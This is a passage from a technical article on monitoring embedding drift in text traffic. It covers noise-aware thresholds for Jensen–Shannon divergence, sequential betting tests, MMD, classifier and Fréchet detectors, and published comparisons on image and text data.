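No single threshold suits all of these traffic levels. A threshold of 0.1 on the distance would cause a false alarm in about 80% of windows of 100 texts, 0.6% of windows of 500, and almost no windows of 50,000. But if a cluster grows from 10% to 15% of traffic, the true distance is only 0.064, so the same threshold would miss the change in a window of 50,000 texts, even though it stands out clearly from the noise.

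The size of the baseline limits how much extra traffic can reduce the noise. With 2,500 baseline texts, the 99th percentile of the distance cannot fall much below 0.04, however many live texts arrive. The monitor also reuses the same baseline, so the baseline's sampling error is the same every day. In windows of 50,000 texts, about 95% of the noise comes from the baseline. A few baselines would then cause false alarms on many days, while most would cause none. This hardly matters with the 500,000 baseline queries and 17,000 daily queries that Gupta and colleagues describe, because the baseline then contributes only about 3% of the noise.

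The formula also helps interpret earlier results. Without any shift, about 1% of scores should exceed 0.002 bits for the sets of 4,000 newsgroup posts that Gupta and colleagues tested. For their sets of 600 comments, about 1% should exceed 0.0065 bits if the baseline was much larger. In the simulation by Karasan and Hekimoğlu, the average JSD for 10 bins and 500 observations was 0.0023 nats, which equals 9/(8 × 500), the prediction for a baseline with fixed shares. If both histograms had varied by chance, the average should have been about 0.0045 nats.

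Significance formulas from genetics are easy to misapply here, because that field often uses a different version of the divergence. *DNA Segmentation as A Model Selection Process* weights the two samples by their lengths instead of equally. With 2,500 baseline texts and 100 live texts, the noise floor of the weighted version is about a seventh of that of the equal-weight version.

### Noise and the number of clusters

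More clusters raise the noise floor, but they also preserve more of the real difference between the texts. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (Liu, Pillutla and colleagues, 2021) gives upper bounds on the errors from sampling and clustering. For two samples of n texts each, grouped into k clusters, the sampling error is at most of order √(k/n), ignoring logarithms. With a good set of clusters, the clustering error is at most of order 1/k. These bounds are equal when k = n^(1/3), the cube-root rule mentioned earlier. Ignoring constants, this is 8 clusters for 500 texts and 37 for 50,000. Pillutla and colleagues give similar bounds for a wider family of measures that includes JSD.

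The n^(1/3) rule assumes a good set of clusters, which k-means may not find. It is also meant for estimating the divergence accurately, whereas a monitor needs to detect changes. In the earlier example, card-reader tickets double from 1% to 2% of traffic, with 500,000 baseline texts and 17,000 live ones. If the tickets share a cluster that holds 10% of traffic, the true divergence is 0.00015 bits, and a monitor with 10 clusters and a 1% false-alarm rate would detect the change about half the time. If 50 clusters give the card reader its own cluster, the divergence is 0.0012 bits, and the monitor would detect the change almost every time, despite the higher noise floor. A company that cares about narrow topics can reasonably start with the number of clusters the rule gives, but it can also use more.

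### Choosing a threshold

The simplest way to set an alert threshold is to copy a rule of thumb. Fiddler's guide advises users to balance sensitivity against false positives but gives no procedure, so many people use the PSI cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these to a 1994 book by Lewis. In an example, Lewis treated a PSI below 0.10 as no cause for action, 0.10 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and anything higher as a material change. The cut-offs do not depend on sample size.

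Potgieter and colleagues simulated the consequences with 10 equally common categories. When nothing had changed, the measured PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 but almost never in samples of 200. When the true PSI was 0.1, the measured PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 and 0.03% of samples of 500. They treat the last figure as a failure to detect a moderate shift, though a cut-off of 0.25 isn't meant to catch a true PSI of 0.1. The false alarms in small samples are a more serious problem. With 2,500 baseline texts, 100 live texts and 10 clusters, the average PSI without drift is 0.094, just under Lewis's first cut-off.

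The chi-square formula adjusts the threshold to the amount of traffic. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the team takes the 99th percentile of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 21.7 for 10 clusters. It multiplies this by (1/8)(1/n + 1/N) and divides by ln 2 to get a threshold in bits. It repeats the calculation for every window because N changes. The approximation is poor when very few texts are expected in some clusters. Liu, Lu and Zhang used a minimum expected count of five for their chi-square test, which is a sensible limit here too.

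A permutation test avoids the approximation by shuffling:

1. Put the cluster numbers of all baseline and live texts into one pool.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into groups of n and N.
3. Compute the JSD between the two groups.
4. Do this 999 times and count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one.
5. Add 1 to the count and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value, roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a score this high.

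Shuffling takes little compute because the monitor doesn't need to embed or cluster anything again. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Yang, 2026) used 200 shuffles with a different drift score and measured false-alarm rates of 5% to 8.5% on synthetic embeddings. With 200 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.5%, so a team that wants a 0.1% false-alarm rate needs at least 999 shuffles.

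To imitate quiet windows, the team uses a bootstrap. Each repetition draws an imitation baseline of n texts and an imitation window of N texts, both at random with replacement from the real baseline, and computes the JSD between them. The threshold is the 99th percentile of these scores. Drawing only the window and comparing it with the real baseline would leave out the baseline's own sampling error. With 2,500 baseline texts and 50,000 live ones, the threshold on the distance would then be about 0.009 instead of 0.04, and almost every quiet window would exceed it.

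The three statistical methods assume that quiet days differ only by random sampling. The fourth method uses scores from past windows in which, as far as anyone knows, nothing was wrong, so it doesn't need that assumption. If those windows are comparable with the next one, a quiet window has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of the previous 99. A 1% threshold therefore requires at least 99 daily scores, or more than three months of data. If traffic levels vary, the team should first divide each score by (1/n + 1/N), so that small windows don't determine the threshold for large ones. The team also has to check the past windows for unnoticed drift, which would make the threshold too high.

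Once a company has enough past scores, they seem the best basis for a threshold, since ordinary traffic is rarely as steady as the formulas assume. The chi-square threshold is a good substitute for the first few months and a useful check afterwards. If scores from periods without known drift are usually several times higher than the chi-square formula predicts, the texts are probably not independent or the mix of topics varies from day to day.

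### When a significant change is too small to matter

The noise floor falls as the window grows, so a significance test on a large window detects changes too small to matter. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day and compares them with a baseline of the same size, using 10 clusters. If one cluster grows from 10% to 10.2% of traffic, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate has about an 80% chance of raising an alarm, which would be statistically correct but of no practical use to an engineer.

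A team therefore also needs a minimum effect size, the smallest change worth an alert. It can choose one by describing such a change and computing the divergence. For example, if the smallest change that matters is a cluster growing from 10% to 15% of texts while the others shrink in proportion, the minimum is 0.0041 bits. An alert should then require a score that is above the noise threshold and that still exceeds the minimum after subtracting the average noise. In windows of 500 texts with a baseline of 2,500, the average noise is 0.0039 bits, so without the subtraction a window with no drift would, on average, score almost as high as the minimum. Stewart gives a more exact correction, the jackknife, which recomputes the score with one text left out at a time and reduces the average error from order 1/N to order 1/N².

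The minimum effect size also determines how much traffic the monitor needs. With 10 clusters and 2,500 baseline texts, the 99th percentile of the noise falls to 0.0041 bits at about 1,500 live texts. With that many live texts, the noise test would detect a cluster's growth from 10% to 15% of traffic about four times in five.

Potgieter and colleagues test whether any category's share has moved by more than a tolerable amount δ, rather than whether anything has changed at all. They work out the largest chi-square divergence that a tolerable shift could produce, add the effect of sampling, and set the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of the resulting distribution. A second tolerance, such as 2δ, creates a middle zone between "acceptable" and "rebuild the model", in which the bank watches more closely.

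This is a better question for a monitor than whether the distributions are identical, but the recommended δ is a multiple of the standard error of a category's share, so it shrinks as the sample grows. In the examples, it is about 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers in 5 categories but only 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories. A tolerance that small brings back much of the problem with large samples. A text monitor would do better with a δ based on the size of change that matters to the company, regardless of traffic. The method also treats the baseline shares as exact, so it needs a large baseline.

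### Window length and delay

Longer windows reduce sampling noise but delay each score. With 17,000 texts a day, 500,000 baseline texts and 10 clusters, the 99th percentile of the noise is about 0.0055 bits for an hour, 0.00024 for a day and 0.00004 for a week. If one cluster grows from 10% to 11% of traffic, the true divergence is 0.00019 bits. An hourly score would hardly change, a daily score would exceed its threshold on about two days in three, and a weekly score would exceed its threshold almost every time.

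If the input changes partway through a window, the window mixes old and new texts, which lowers the score. If the card reader launches at noon, only half of that day's texts come from the new mix. For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly in proportion to the square of the change in cluster shares, so half the change gives only about a quarter of the score. The alarm may not come until the end of the following day.

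A sliding window can reduce this delay, for example one that covers the last 24 hours and moves forward every hour. This creates 24 times as many chances for a false alarm as a daily window, though consecutive windows overlap so much that the false alarms tend to come in runs. A simpler arrangement is to compute an hourly score with a high minimum effect size and a daily or weekly score with a lower minimum. The hourly score can then detect a broken contact form within an hour or two, while the longer windows detect gradual growth in a topic.

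### Fixed and rolling baselines

So far the baseline has been fixed. A rolling baseline, such as the previous 30 days, adapts to lasting changes, so the team doesn't have to update it by hand. But as it takes in the drifted data, the drift score falls. If the mix of tickets changes once and then stays the same, half of a 30-day baseline comes from the new mix after 15 days, and the score has fallen to about a quarter of its initial value. After 30 days it is back at the noise floor, even if the classifier still misfiles every card-reader ticket. Drift that builds up slowly over a year might never produce a high score.

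*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes the same weakness in conformal test martingales, a family of sequential tests that rank each new observation among all earlier ones. After a shift, the earlier observations gradually come to include more shifted data, so new observations start to look typical and the evidence of a shift weakens.

A fixed baseline is better for the main score because the team wants to know whether traffic still resembles the data on which it tested the model. However, a permanent change in traffic will keep triggering alarms. Once the company has decided to keep selling card readers and has checked the classifier on the new tickets, it should choose a new baseline that includes those tickets. The team can also run a rolling score to show when a change happened, because that score peaks soon after the change and then declines.

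### Weekly cycles, bots and repeated texts

Many services have a different mix of users at the weekend. If the baseline covers whole weeks, Sundays may trigger drift alerts every week for a difference that is real but expected. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, mention day-of-week effects, product launches and promotions as common reasons for rates to change over time in online experiments. Bookkeeping software would also have cycles at the end of the month and before tax deadlines.

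A seven-day window removes the weekly cycle because it always contains each day of the week once, but it is slow to detect drift. Comparing Sundays only with past Sundays is faster, but collecting 99 quiet Sundays takes almost two years. Separate baselines and thresholds for weekdays and weekends are a practical compromise. Yearly cycles are harder to handle because few companies have enough years of comparable traffic, so the team may have to note the dates on the dashboard.

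The formulas also assume that the texts are independent, which is often untrue because one customer may write several times about the same problem. If 1,000 customers each send five tickets that all land in the same cluster, the window has 5,000 texts but only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Its contribution to the noise floor is then five times what the formula predicts. When each person's texts are only partly alike, this factor falls to 1 + (s − 1)ρ, where s is the number of texts per person and ρ is the correlation between two texts from the same person. With five texts per person and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2.

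Bots can cause larger distortions. Suppose 500 of the day's 17,000 texts are copies of an error report sent by one customer's faulty script, and all of them land in a cluster that normally holds 10% of traffic. That cluster's share rises to 12.6%, and the divergence is about 0.0013 bits, five times the daily noise threshold. This is input drift because the inputs have changed, but only one customer caused it.

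Counting each user at most once per cluster in each window, and in the baseline too, prevents one user from dominating the score. This is safer than deleting duplicate texts, because an outage can lead hundreds of customers to paste the same error message, and the monitor should react to that. A team that prefers to count every text can have the permutation test or bootstrap draw whole users instead of single texts, which raises the threshold to match the real noise.

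### False alarms over many tests

A team that runs a test with a 1% false-alarm rate every day should expect 3 or 4 false alarms a year. If the daily results are independent, the probability of at least one in a year is 97%. An hourly test would produce about 88 false alarms a year, and daily tests on each of ten products or languages would produce about 36.

The expected number of false alarms is a better basis for the threshold than a conventional percentage such as 1%. A team that accepts one false alarm a year from a daily test needs a false-alarm rate of 1/365, or 0.27%. With 10 clusters, the corresponding chi-square percentile is about 25.2, compared with 21.7 for a 1% rate, so raising the JSD threshold by only 16% removes most false alarms. Real scores may have more extreme values than the chi-square distribution predicts, so the team should check the threshold against past windows.

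The simplest correction for several tests on the same day is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With ten products, each test would use 0.1% instead of 1%. Yang's system also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no higher than its rank times α/m, and raises an alarm for that test and all those before it. It misses less real drift than Bonferroni's correction when several products drift at once, but it allows more false alarms. Neither correction accounts for repeated testing over time unless the team includes tests from other days in the total.

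Repetition matters even more when the monitor runs a test after every observation. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated indefinitely. *Who Drifted* (2026) gives an example from monitoring automated judges (language models that grade other models' answers). A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another. When there was drift, 16 of 60 detections in the first dataset and 10 of 60 in the second came before the change. A daily test has the same problem, but it would raise fewer false alarms because it runs less often.

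### Sequential tests

A sequential test is designed for repeated checking. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general form, in which the test computes a statistic from all observations so far and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a limit that keeps false alarms rare. Within that constraint, the goal is to detect a real change as quickly as possible.

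The test by Lindon and Malek suits cluster counts well. They designed it for problems such as checking whether an online experiment assigns users to its groups in the intended proportions. It keeps a running number, the odds that the shares have changed, which starts at 1. Before each text arrives, the test predicts the share of every cluster by mixing an initial guess with the counts so far. When the text arrives, the test updates the odds:

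new odds = old odds × (predicted share of the text's cluster) / (baseline share of that cluster)

Suppose the mobile-app cluster contains 10% of the baseline texts and the test now predicts 12%. A mobile-app ticket multiplies the odds by 12/10 = 1.2. If the test lumps all other clusters together, any other ticket multiplies them by 88/90 ≈ 0.978. When nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.978 = 1, so the odds don't grow on average. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The team can therefore check the odds after every text and raise an alarm at 100, with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm however long the test runs.

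After a real change, each text raises the logarithm of the odds on average by the KL divergence of the new shares from the baseline. If a cluster grows from 10% to 15% of texts, this is about 0.012 nats per text, so the odds could reach 100 after about 380 texts if the new shares were known from the start. In practice, they must be estimated from the texts. With 10 clusters that are equally common in the baseline and a uniform prior over the new shares, reaching odds of 100 would take roughly 2,000 texts, or about three hours at 17,000 texts a day.

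The test has two weaknesses as a drift monitor. During a long quiet period the odds fall far below 1, so the test takes longer to detect a change that comes months later. The test also treats the baseline shares as exact, but shares estimated from a sample are always slightly wrong, and any error is certain to cause a false alarm eventually. By a rough calculation, a baseline of 2,500 texts would typically cause one after about 20,000 live texts, or just over a day of traffic. With 500,000 baseline texts, it would take more than a year.

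Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, address both problems with a method for text and images. They describe monitoring as a game in which a bettor wins money if the data have changed. Before each text arrives, the bettor chooses a function f that should be higher after a change than before it. The return r is the value of f for the new text minus its average over a calibration set, which plays the role of the baseline. The bettor stakes a fraction λ, and the total wealth M changes as follows:

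M(new) = (1 + M(old)) × (1 + λr)

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. Adding 1 to M before each update starts a new bet with every text, so a long quiet period doesn't make a later change harder to detect. In a cluster monitor, f could be 1 for mobile-app tickets and 0 for all others. If M is 20, λ is 0.5 and the mobile-app cluster has 10% of the calibration set, a mobile-app ticket raises M to 21 × 1.45 ≈ 30.5, and any other ticket leaves it at 21 × 0.95 ≈ 20.

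The limit controls the average run length, which is the average time until the first false alarm. When nothing has changed, M grows by about 1 per text on average, so it takes at least 1/α texts on average to reach the limit of 1/α. A team that receives 17,000 texts a day and wants an average of at least a year between false alarms would set 1/α to about 6.2 million. This guarantee is weaker than Lindon and Malek's, because false alarms will still happen occasionally, but it suits a monitor that runs indefinitely.

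The bettor can change f at any time based on past texts, so the monitor can learn what kind of change is under way. Zhou and colleagues tested bettors that learn from embeddings and others that use concepts proposed by a language model. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm level. The concept-based monitors were fastest when the change affected only a few concepts that people could name.

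The sequential test's guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set. In experiments, 30 calibration examples were enough to control false alarms well. But a small set leaves a lasting error in the average that the monitor subtracts, and this error could add up over millions of texts, so a busy service should use far more than 30. The test also assumes independent observations, so weekly cycles and bots can distort its results, as they do with a daily score. For a team that reviews alerts once a day, a JSD score with a threshold from past windows and a minimum effect size is easier to maintain. A sequential test is worth the extra work when a delay of several hours would be harmful.

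## Other ways to compare two sets of embeddings

A monitor can also compare two sets of embeddings without clustering them. It can compare their averages, their individual coordinates, the distances between texts, or how easily a classifier distinguishes the two sets. These methods use the same embeddings as the cluster histogram, but each needs its own threshold, which a team can set using permutation tests or past windows.

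Three small examples help to show how they differ:

- **Polarised feedback.** One direction in the embedding space runs from angry to delighted, with clusters at −1, 0 and +1. Their shares change from 25%, 50% and 25% to 40%, 20% and 40%.
- **Hidden card readers.** Half of the baseline tickets are about billing, at (0, 0), and half are about the mobile app, at (10, 0). In the production window, card-reader tickets at (10, 2) replace half of the app tickets. They are still nearest to the app centroid, so each cluster keeps its 50% share.
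- **Broken correlation.** This is the earlier example of two coordinates that always match in the baseline and always differ in production.

The JSD between the cluster histograms is 0.073 bits for the polarised feedback. It is zero for the hidden card readers, and also for the broken correlation if ties break evenly.

### Distance between averages

The simplest detector averages the baseline vectors into μ_b and the live vectors into μ_w, then measures ‖μ_b − μ_w‖. This takes one pass through the texts, and the monitor needs to store only μ_b from the baseline.

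If a new topic makes up a fraction ε of traffic and its average vector is ν, the overall average moves by ε‖ν − μ_b‖. For embeddings of length 1, sampling alone produces an average squared distance of

(1 − ‖μ‖²)(1/n + 1/N)

where n and N are the numbers of baseline and live texts. With 500,000 baseline texts, 17,000 live texts and the small MiniLM encoder, whose mean vector has a length of 0.19, the typical distance without drift is about 0.008. Suppose card-reader tickets lie 0.8 from the baseline average. At 1% of traffic they move the average by 0.008, which is no more than the noise, but at 7% they move it by 0.056.

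This detector misses the change in the polarised feedback, because the extra angry texts cancel out the extra delighted ones and the average stays at 0.

Some teams use the cosine distance between the averages instead, but this distance depends heavily on the encoder. If an average of length 0.19 moves by 0.05 perpendicular to its direction, the cosine distance is 0.033. If the average has length 0.85, as it might with the large E5 encoder, the same move gives a cosine distance of only 0.0017.

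### One test per coordinate

A team can also treat each coordinate as an ordinary numeric column. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes the share of texts whose value is at most z, in the baseline and in the window, and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

Z = max over z of |F_b(z) − F_w(z)|

With 500,000 baseline texts and 17,000 live ones, Bonferroni's correction for 300 coordinates raises the gap needed for an alarm at the 1% level only from about 0.013 to about 0.018. The bigger drawback is that the alarm depends on the one coordinate that moved most. If a new topic moves 200 coordinates slightly, the test does not account for the fact that they all moved together.

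Evidently AI, which maintains an open-source monitoring library, counts how many embedding coordinates have drifted. For each coordinate, it measures the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, which is the average distance the values in one set would have to move to match the distribution of the other. A coordinate counts as drifted if this distance exceeds 0.1 standard deviations, and an alarm might go off when 20% of coordinates have drifted. Evidently AI argues that this method needs no correction for multiple tests, since a few wrongly flagged coordinates hardly affect the total.

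That seems right for large samples, but the suggested settings are fairly insensitive. When a new topic makes up 7% of traffic, a coordinate's Wasserstein distance is 7% of the distance between the new topic and the baseline on that coordinate. The coordinate counts as drifted only if that distance between topic and baseline exceeds 1.4 standard deviations. In the example where card-reader tickets lie 0.8 from the average, their mean on a typical coordinate differs by only about 0.8 standard deviations, so the detector would probably miss them.

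These tests also miss the broken correlation, like any method that looks at each coordinate separately. Testing every coordinate can also be slow. Yang measured 75 milliseconds for KS tests on 100 columns, and the time grew in proportion to the number of columns. At that rate, 768 coordinates would take almost 600 milliseconds, about as long as the multivariate test in the same system.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

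Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares texts in pairs. A kernel turns the distance between two vectors into a similarity, which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The squared MMD is the average similarity between two baseline texts, plus the average similarity between two live texts, minus twice the average similarity between a baseline text and a live text. If the live texts come from the same distribution as the baseline, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so MMD can detect any change in the distribution of the vectors given enough texts.

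How many texts are enough depends on the bandwidth σ. For the hidden card readers, the billing tickets cancel out and the formula reduces to

MMD² = (1 − k(app, card reader)) / 8

The app and card-reader tickets are 2 apart, and the billing and app tickets are 10 apart. MMD² is 0.108 with σ = 1 but only 0.0025 with σ = 10, because the wider kernel barely distinguishes app tickets from card-reader tickets. Many programs set σ to the median distance between texts by default. In a varied collection, the median is usually a distance between texts on different topics, so this default may be poor at detecting changes within a topic.

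The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Comparing 17,000 live texts with 500,000 baseline texts takes 8.5 billion similarities, and comparing the baseline texts with each other takes another 125 billion. A team can use a random sample of the baseline, or approximate the kernel with random Fourier features. The second method multiplies each embedding by random weights, adds random offsets and takes cosines. This transformation lets each set's average reflect the shape of its distribution, and the squared distance between the two averages approximates MMD². The computation then grows in proportion to the number of texts instead of its square.

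Yang compared the fast and exact versions in July 2026, as part of a monitoring system he built. Each comparison used two sets of 500 synthetic vectors with 768 coordinates:

| Change | Fast MMD | Exact MMD | Fast p-value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Mild | 0.068 | 0.056 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Severe | 0.264 | 0.266 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

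Exact and fast MMD led to the same decisions, but fast MMD was well above zero without drift, so a threshold set with exact MMD would be wrong for it. The p-values below 0.001 are also too low for a test with 200 shuffles to support.

In a separate test of the bandwidth σ, the fast version detected every mild and severe change when σ was at least half the median distance. At a quarter of the median, it detected 6.5% of mild changes and 51.5% of severe ones. A σ that is too small makes almost all texts look unrelated, so it can reduce detection as much as one that is too large.

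These experiments are weak evidence about text. Yang created the drift by moving the mean of the vectors, which a simple distance between averages might also have detected. The fast version also had only a small speed advantage at this scale. It used 500 random features, so for 500 texts it needs a similar amount of computation to exact MMD. For 17,000 texts, it would need about a thirty-fourth as much.

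*Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (Khaki, Aditya and colleagues, 2023) describes another shortcut, developed at Amazon, which averages the embeddings in small batches and computes MMD on the batch averages. This greatly reduces the number of pairs, but it also loses much of MMD's ability to detect changes that leave the overall average the same. The average of 64 polarised feedback texts would be close to 0 both before and after the change, so the detector would behave much more like a distance between averages.

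### A classifier that separates old texts from new ones

Another approach is to train a classifier to guess whether a text comes from the baseline or the production window. Rabanser and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of baseline and live texts, and split each set in half.
2. Train a classifier on one half of each to tell baseline from production.
3. Test it on the other halves.
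4. Raise an alarm if its accuracy is significantly above 50%.

The texts in step 3 must be ones the classifier was not trained on, since a flexible classifier can memorise its training texts. All of a customer's tickets should also go in the same half, because the classifier may otherwise recognise a customer who wrote several times that day.

This detector is closely related to JSD. As in the coin-toss explanation of JSD, a classifier is given a text and predicts which set it came from. If the two sets are equally large, the best possible classifier has an average log loss of 1 − JSD bits, where JSD is the divergence between the full distributions of vectors. The cluster monitor's score is how far below 1 bit the best classifier could bring its log loss if it were given only the cluster number. For the hidden card readers, that is 0 bits, compared with 0.156 bits for a classifier given the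 whole vector.

Instead of accuracy, Evidently AI uses ROC-AUC, here the probability that the classifier gives a random live text a higher "production" score than a random baseline text. It suggests an alarm threshold of 0.55. If a new topic makes up a fraction ε of the window and nothing else has changed, even a perfect classifier reaches only

AUC = 0.5 + ε/2

The other live texts look just like the baseline, so the classifier cannot separate them. A threshold of 0.55 therefore raises an alarm only when a new topic reaches 10% of traffic, and it would miss card-reader tickets at 7%. A threshold based on sampling noise would be much lower. With 8,500 held-out texts from each set, an AUC threshold of 0.51 gives a 1% false-alarm rate and corresponds to a new topic at 2% of traffic.

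The type of classifier also matters. Logistic regression can only learn a single flat boundary, so it does no better than chance on the polarised feedback or the broken correlation. A decision forest or a small neural network can detect both.

A flexible classifier also detects differences that don't matter. For example, adding the same privacy notice to every ticket could bring the AUC close to 1. The team also has to train a new classifier for every window, which takes more compute than counting clusters. But the team can then sort the live texts by the classifier's score and read those that look least like the baseline. Deepchecks, another monitoring library, also uses this kind of detector, as its guide *Embeddings Drift* explains.

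### Fréchet distance and DriftLens

The Fréchet distance treats each set of vectors as a Gaussian cloud, which a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ describe completely. The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The score is

‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2√(Σ_bΣ_w))

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Strictly, this is the square of the distance. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026), which applies the same score to data from connected devices, calls the two parts "mean shift" and "covariance shift". Neither can be negative, so the score is never lower than the squared distance between averages.

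Unlike a distance between averages, the Fréchet score responds to the polarised feedback, because the variance rises from 0.5 to 0.8. It also responds to the broken correlation, but it can't detect a change that leaves the mean and covariance the same. Suppose five clusters at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 each hold 20% of the texts, and the shares change to 22.5%, 10%, 35%, 10% and 22.5%. The mean is still 0 and the variance 2, so the Fréchet score is zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the cluster histograms is 0.04 bits, more than in the earlier four-cluster example.

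*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents DriftLens, an open-source tool built around this score. DriftLens takes vectors from inside the deployed classifier and reduces them to 150 coordinates with PCA, because estimating a covariance matrix for d coordinates requires at least about d texts in every window. Even with 150 coordinates, the matrix has 11,325 distinct numbers to estimate, so the score is well above zero when there is no drift. DriftLens therefore scores 10,000 random windows from data without drift, removes the highest 1% of scores, and sets the threshold from the rest.

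DriftLens also computes a separate score for each category that the classifier predicts. In one example, a classifier trained on world news, business and sport began to receive articles on science and technology. The score rose most for world news, then for business, and hardly at all for sport. From these scores, an engineer can see roughly which categories the classifier is assigning the new articles to.

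The baseline needs to be summarised only once, so its size barely affects the amount of computation needed each day. With 500,000 baseline items and windows of up to 10,000, each check took at most 0.2 seconds on a laptop, excluding the time to compute the embeddings.

The table shows how each detector responds to the three examples. The rows use different units, so the relevant comparison is between each score and its value without drift (0.5 for the classifiers and 0 for the rest).

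| Detector | Polarised feedback | Hidden card readers | Broken correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between averages | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Largest KS gap in any coordinate | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| MMD² with σ = 1 | 0.032 | 0.108 | 0.748 |
| AUC of the best linear classifier | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| AUC of the best flexible classifier | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet score | 0.035 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| JSD between cluster histograms, in bits | 0.073 | 0 | 0 |

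Only MMD, the flexible classifier and the Fréchet score respond to all three examples. The examples have no sampling noise, though, and a detector that in theory responds to every kind of change may need far more texts than a simpler one designed for the kind that occurred.

### An early comparison on images

Rabanser and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2018. They took two collections of small images with ten categories each, and altered the test images by adding noise, rotating them or removing some of a category. They then measured how often each detector raised an alarm at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%:

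| Detector | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on an image classifier's ten output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained neural network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old images from new ones | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Chi-square test on the shares of predicted categories | 22% | 46% | 57% |

They were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the correction for multiple tests. But which method did better depended on the vectors. With 1,000 images, MMD was slightly ahead on the compressed images (61% to 56%), and KS was far ahead on the output probabilities (70% to 50%). They didn't test MMD on more than 1,000 images because of the computation it required.

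The chi-square test is the method most similar to the cluster monitor, because it also puts every input in one of a few bins and compares the shares. It detected the fewest changes in the larger samples. KS tests on the same image classifier's output probabilities did much better, so much of the chi-square test's weakness came from keeping only the most likely category. This is a concern for cluster histograms too, but many of the changes were noise or rotation, which a histogram of categories is poorly suited to detect. A monitor for support tickets mostly looks for changes in the mix of topics, which a histogram should detect best.

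### Comparisons on text

Feldhans, Wilke and colleagues (2021) got a different result with text in *Drift Detection in Text Data with Document Embeddings*. They compared KS tests with MMD-type tests and with least-squares density difference (LSDD), which directly estimates the difference between two densities. According to EML4U, the project that published their code, the data were Amazon film reviews and tweets about the 2020 US election. They embedded these with a BERT model tuned on the reviews and with Doc2Vec, an older method that learns one vector per document.

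MMD and LSDD both outperformed the KS tests, and the detectors worked better on embeddings with fewer dimensions. The result makes sense if a change in topic shifts many coordinates slightly, since MMD and LSDD combine those shifts while the corrected KS tests rely on the largest one. Rabanser and colleagues applied their KS tests to only ten output probabilities, each with a clear meaning, so a change was more likely to be concentrated in a few of them.

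Sodar and Sekseria (2023), in *Detecting Covariate Drift in Text Data Using Document Embeddings and Dimensionality Reduction*, tested KS and MMD on news articles. Their baseline was 15,000 articles on world news, business and technology. Each test set had 5,000 articles, with anything from none to all of them about sport, and they drew five sets at every level. These are the average p-values without any sport:

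| Embedding | KS | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, compressed | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Once sport made up 10% of the articles, both tests detected it with nearly every embedding. A new topic with 500 articles was so easy to detect that it didn't show which test was more sensitive.

When there is no drift, p-values should average about 0.5, but in Sodar and Sekseria's experiment both KS and MMD gave far lower ones with TF-IDF and Doc2Vec. A likely reason is that the researchers fitted these two embeddings to the baseline articles, so the baseline vectors differed slightly from those of any new articles. BERT was trained on other texts, and its p-values look normal. If the fitting is the reason, MMD was correctly detecting a difference that the experiment had created. Sodar and Sekseria treat that detection with TF-IDF as a false alarm and conclude that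 KS is the more reliable test. A team that fits its encoder to the baseline should compare live texts with baseline texts that it held out from the fitting.

Evidently AI compared five detectors: Euclidean distance between averages, cosine distance between averages, the share of drifted coordinates, MMD, and a classifier. It embedded Wikipedia comments, news headlines and food reviews with both BERT and FastText, an older word-based method, and repeated every test after reducing the vectors to 30 dimensions. To create drift, it gradually added toxic comments, articles from one news category or neutral reviews.

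It recommends the classifier as the default because its results were consistent across embeddings and its score is easy to interpret. It ranks the share of drifted coordinates a close second. The food reviews were the hardest case, since neutral and positive reviews overlap in the embedding space. Euclidean distance and MMD responded weakly to the change in these reviews, and the share of drifted coordinates did not detect it.

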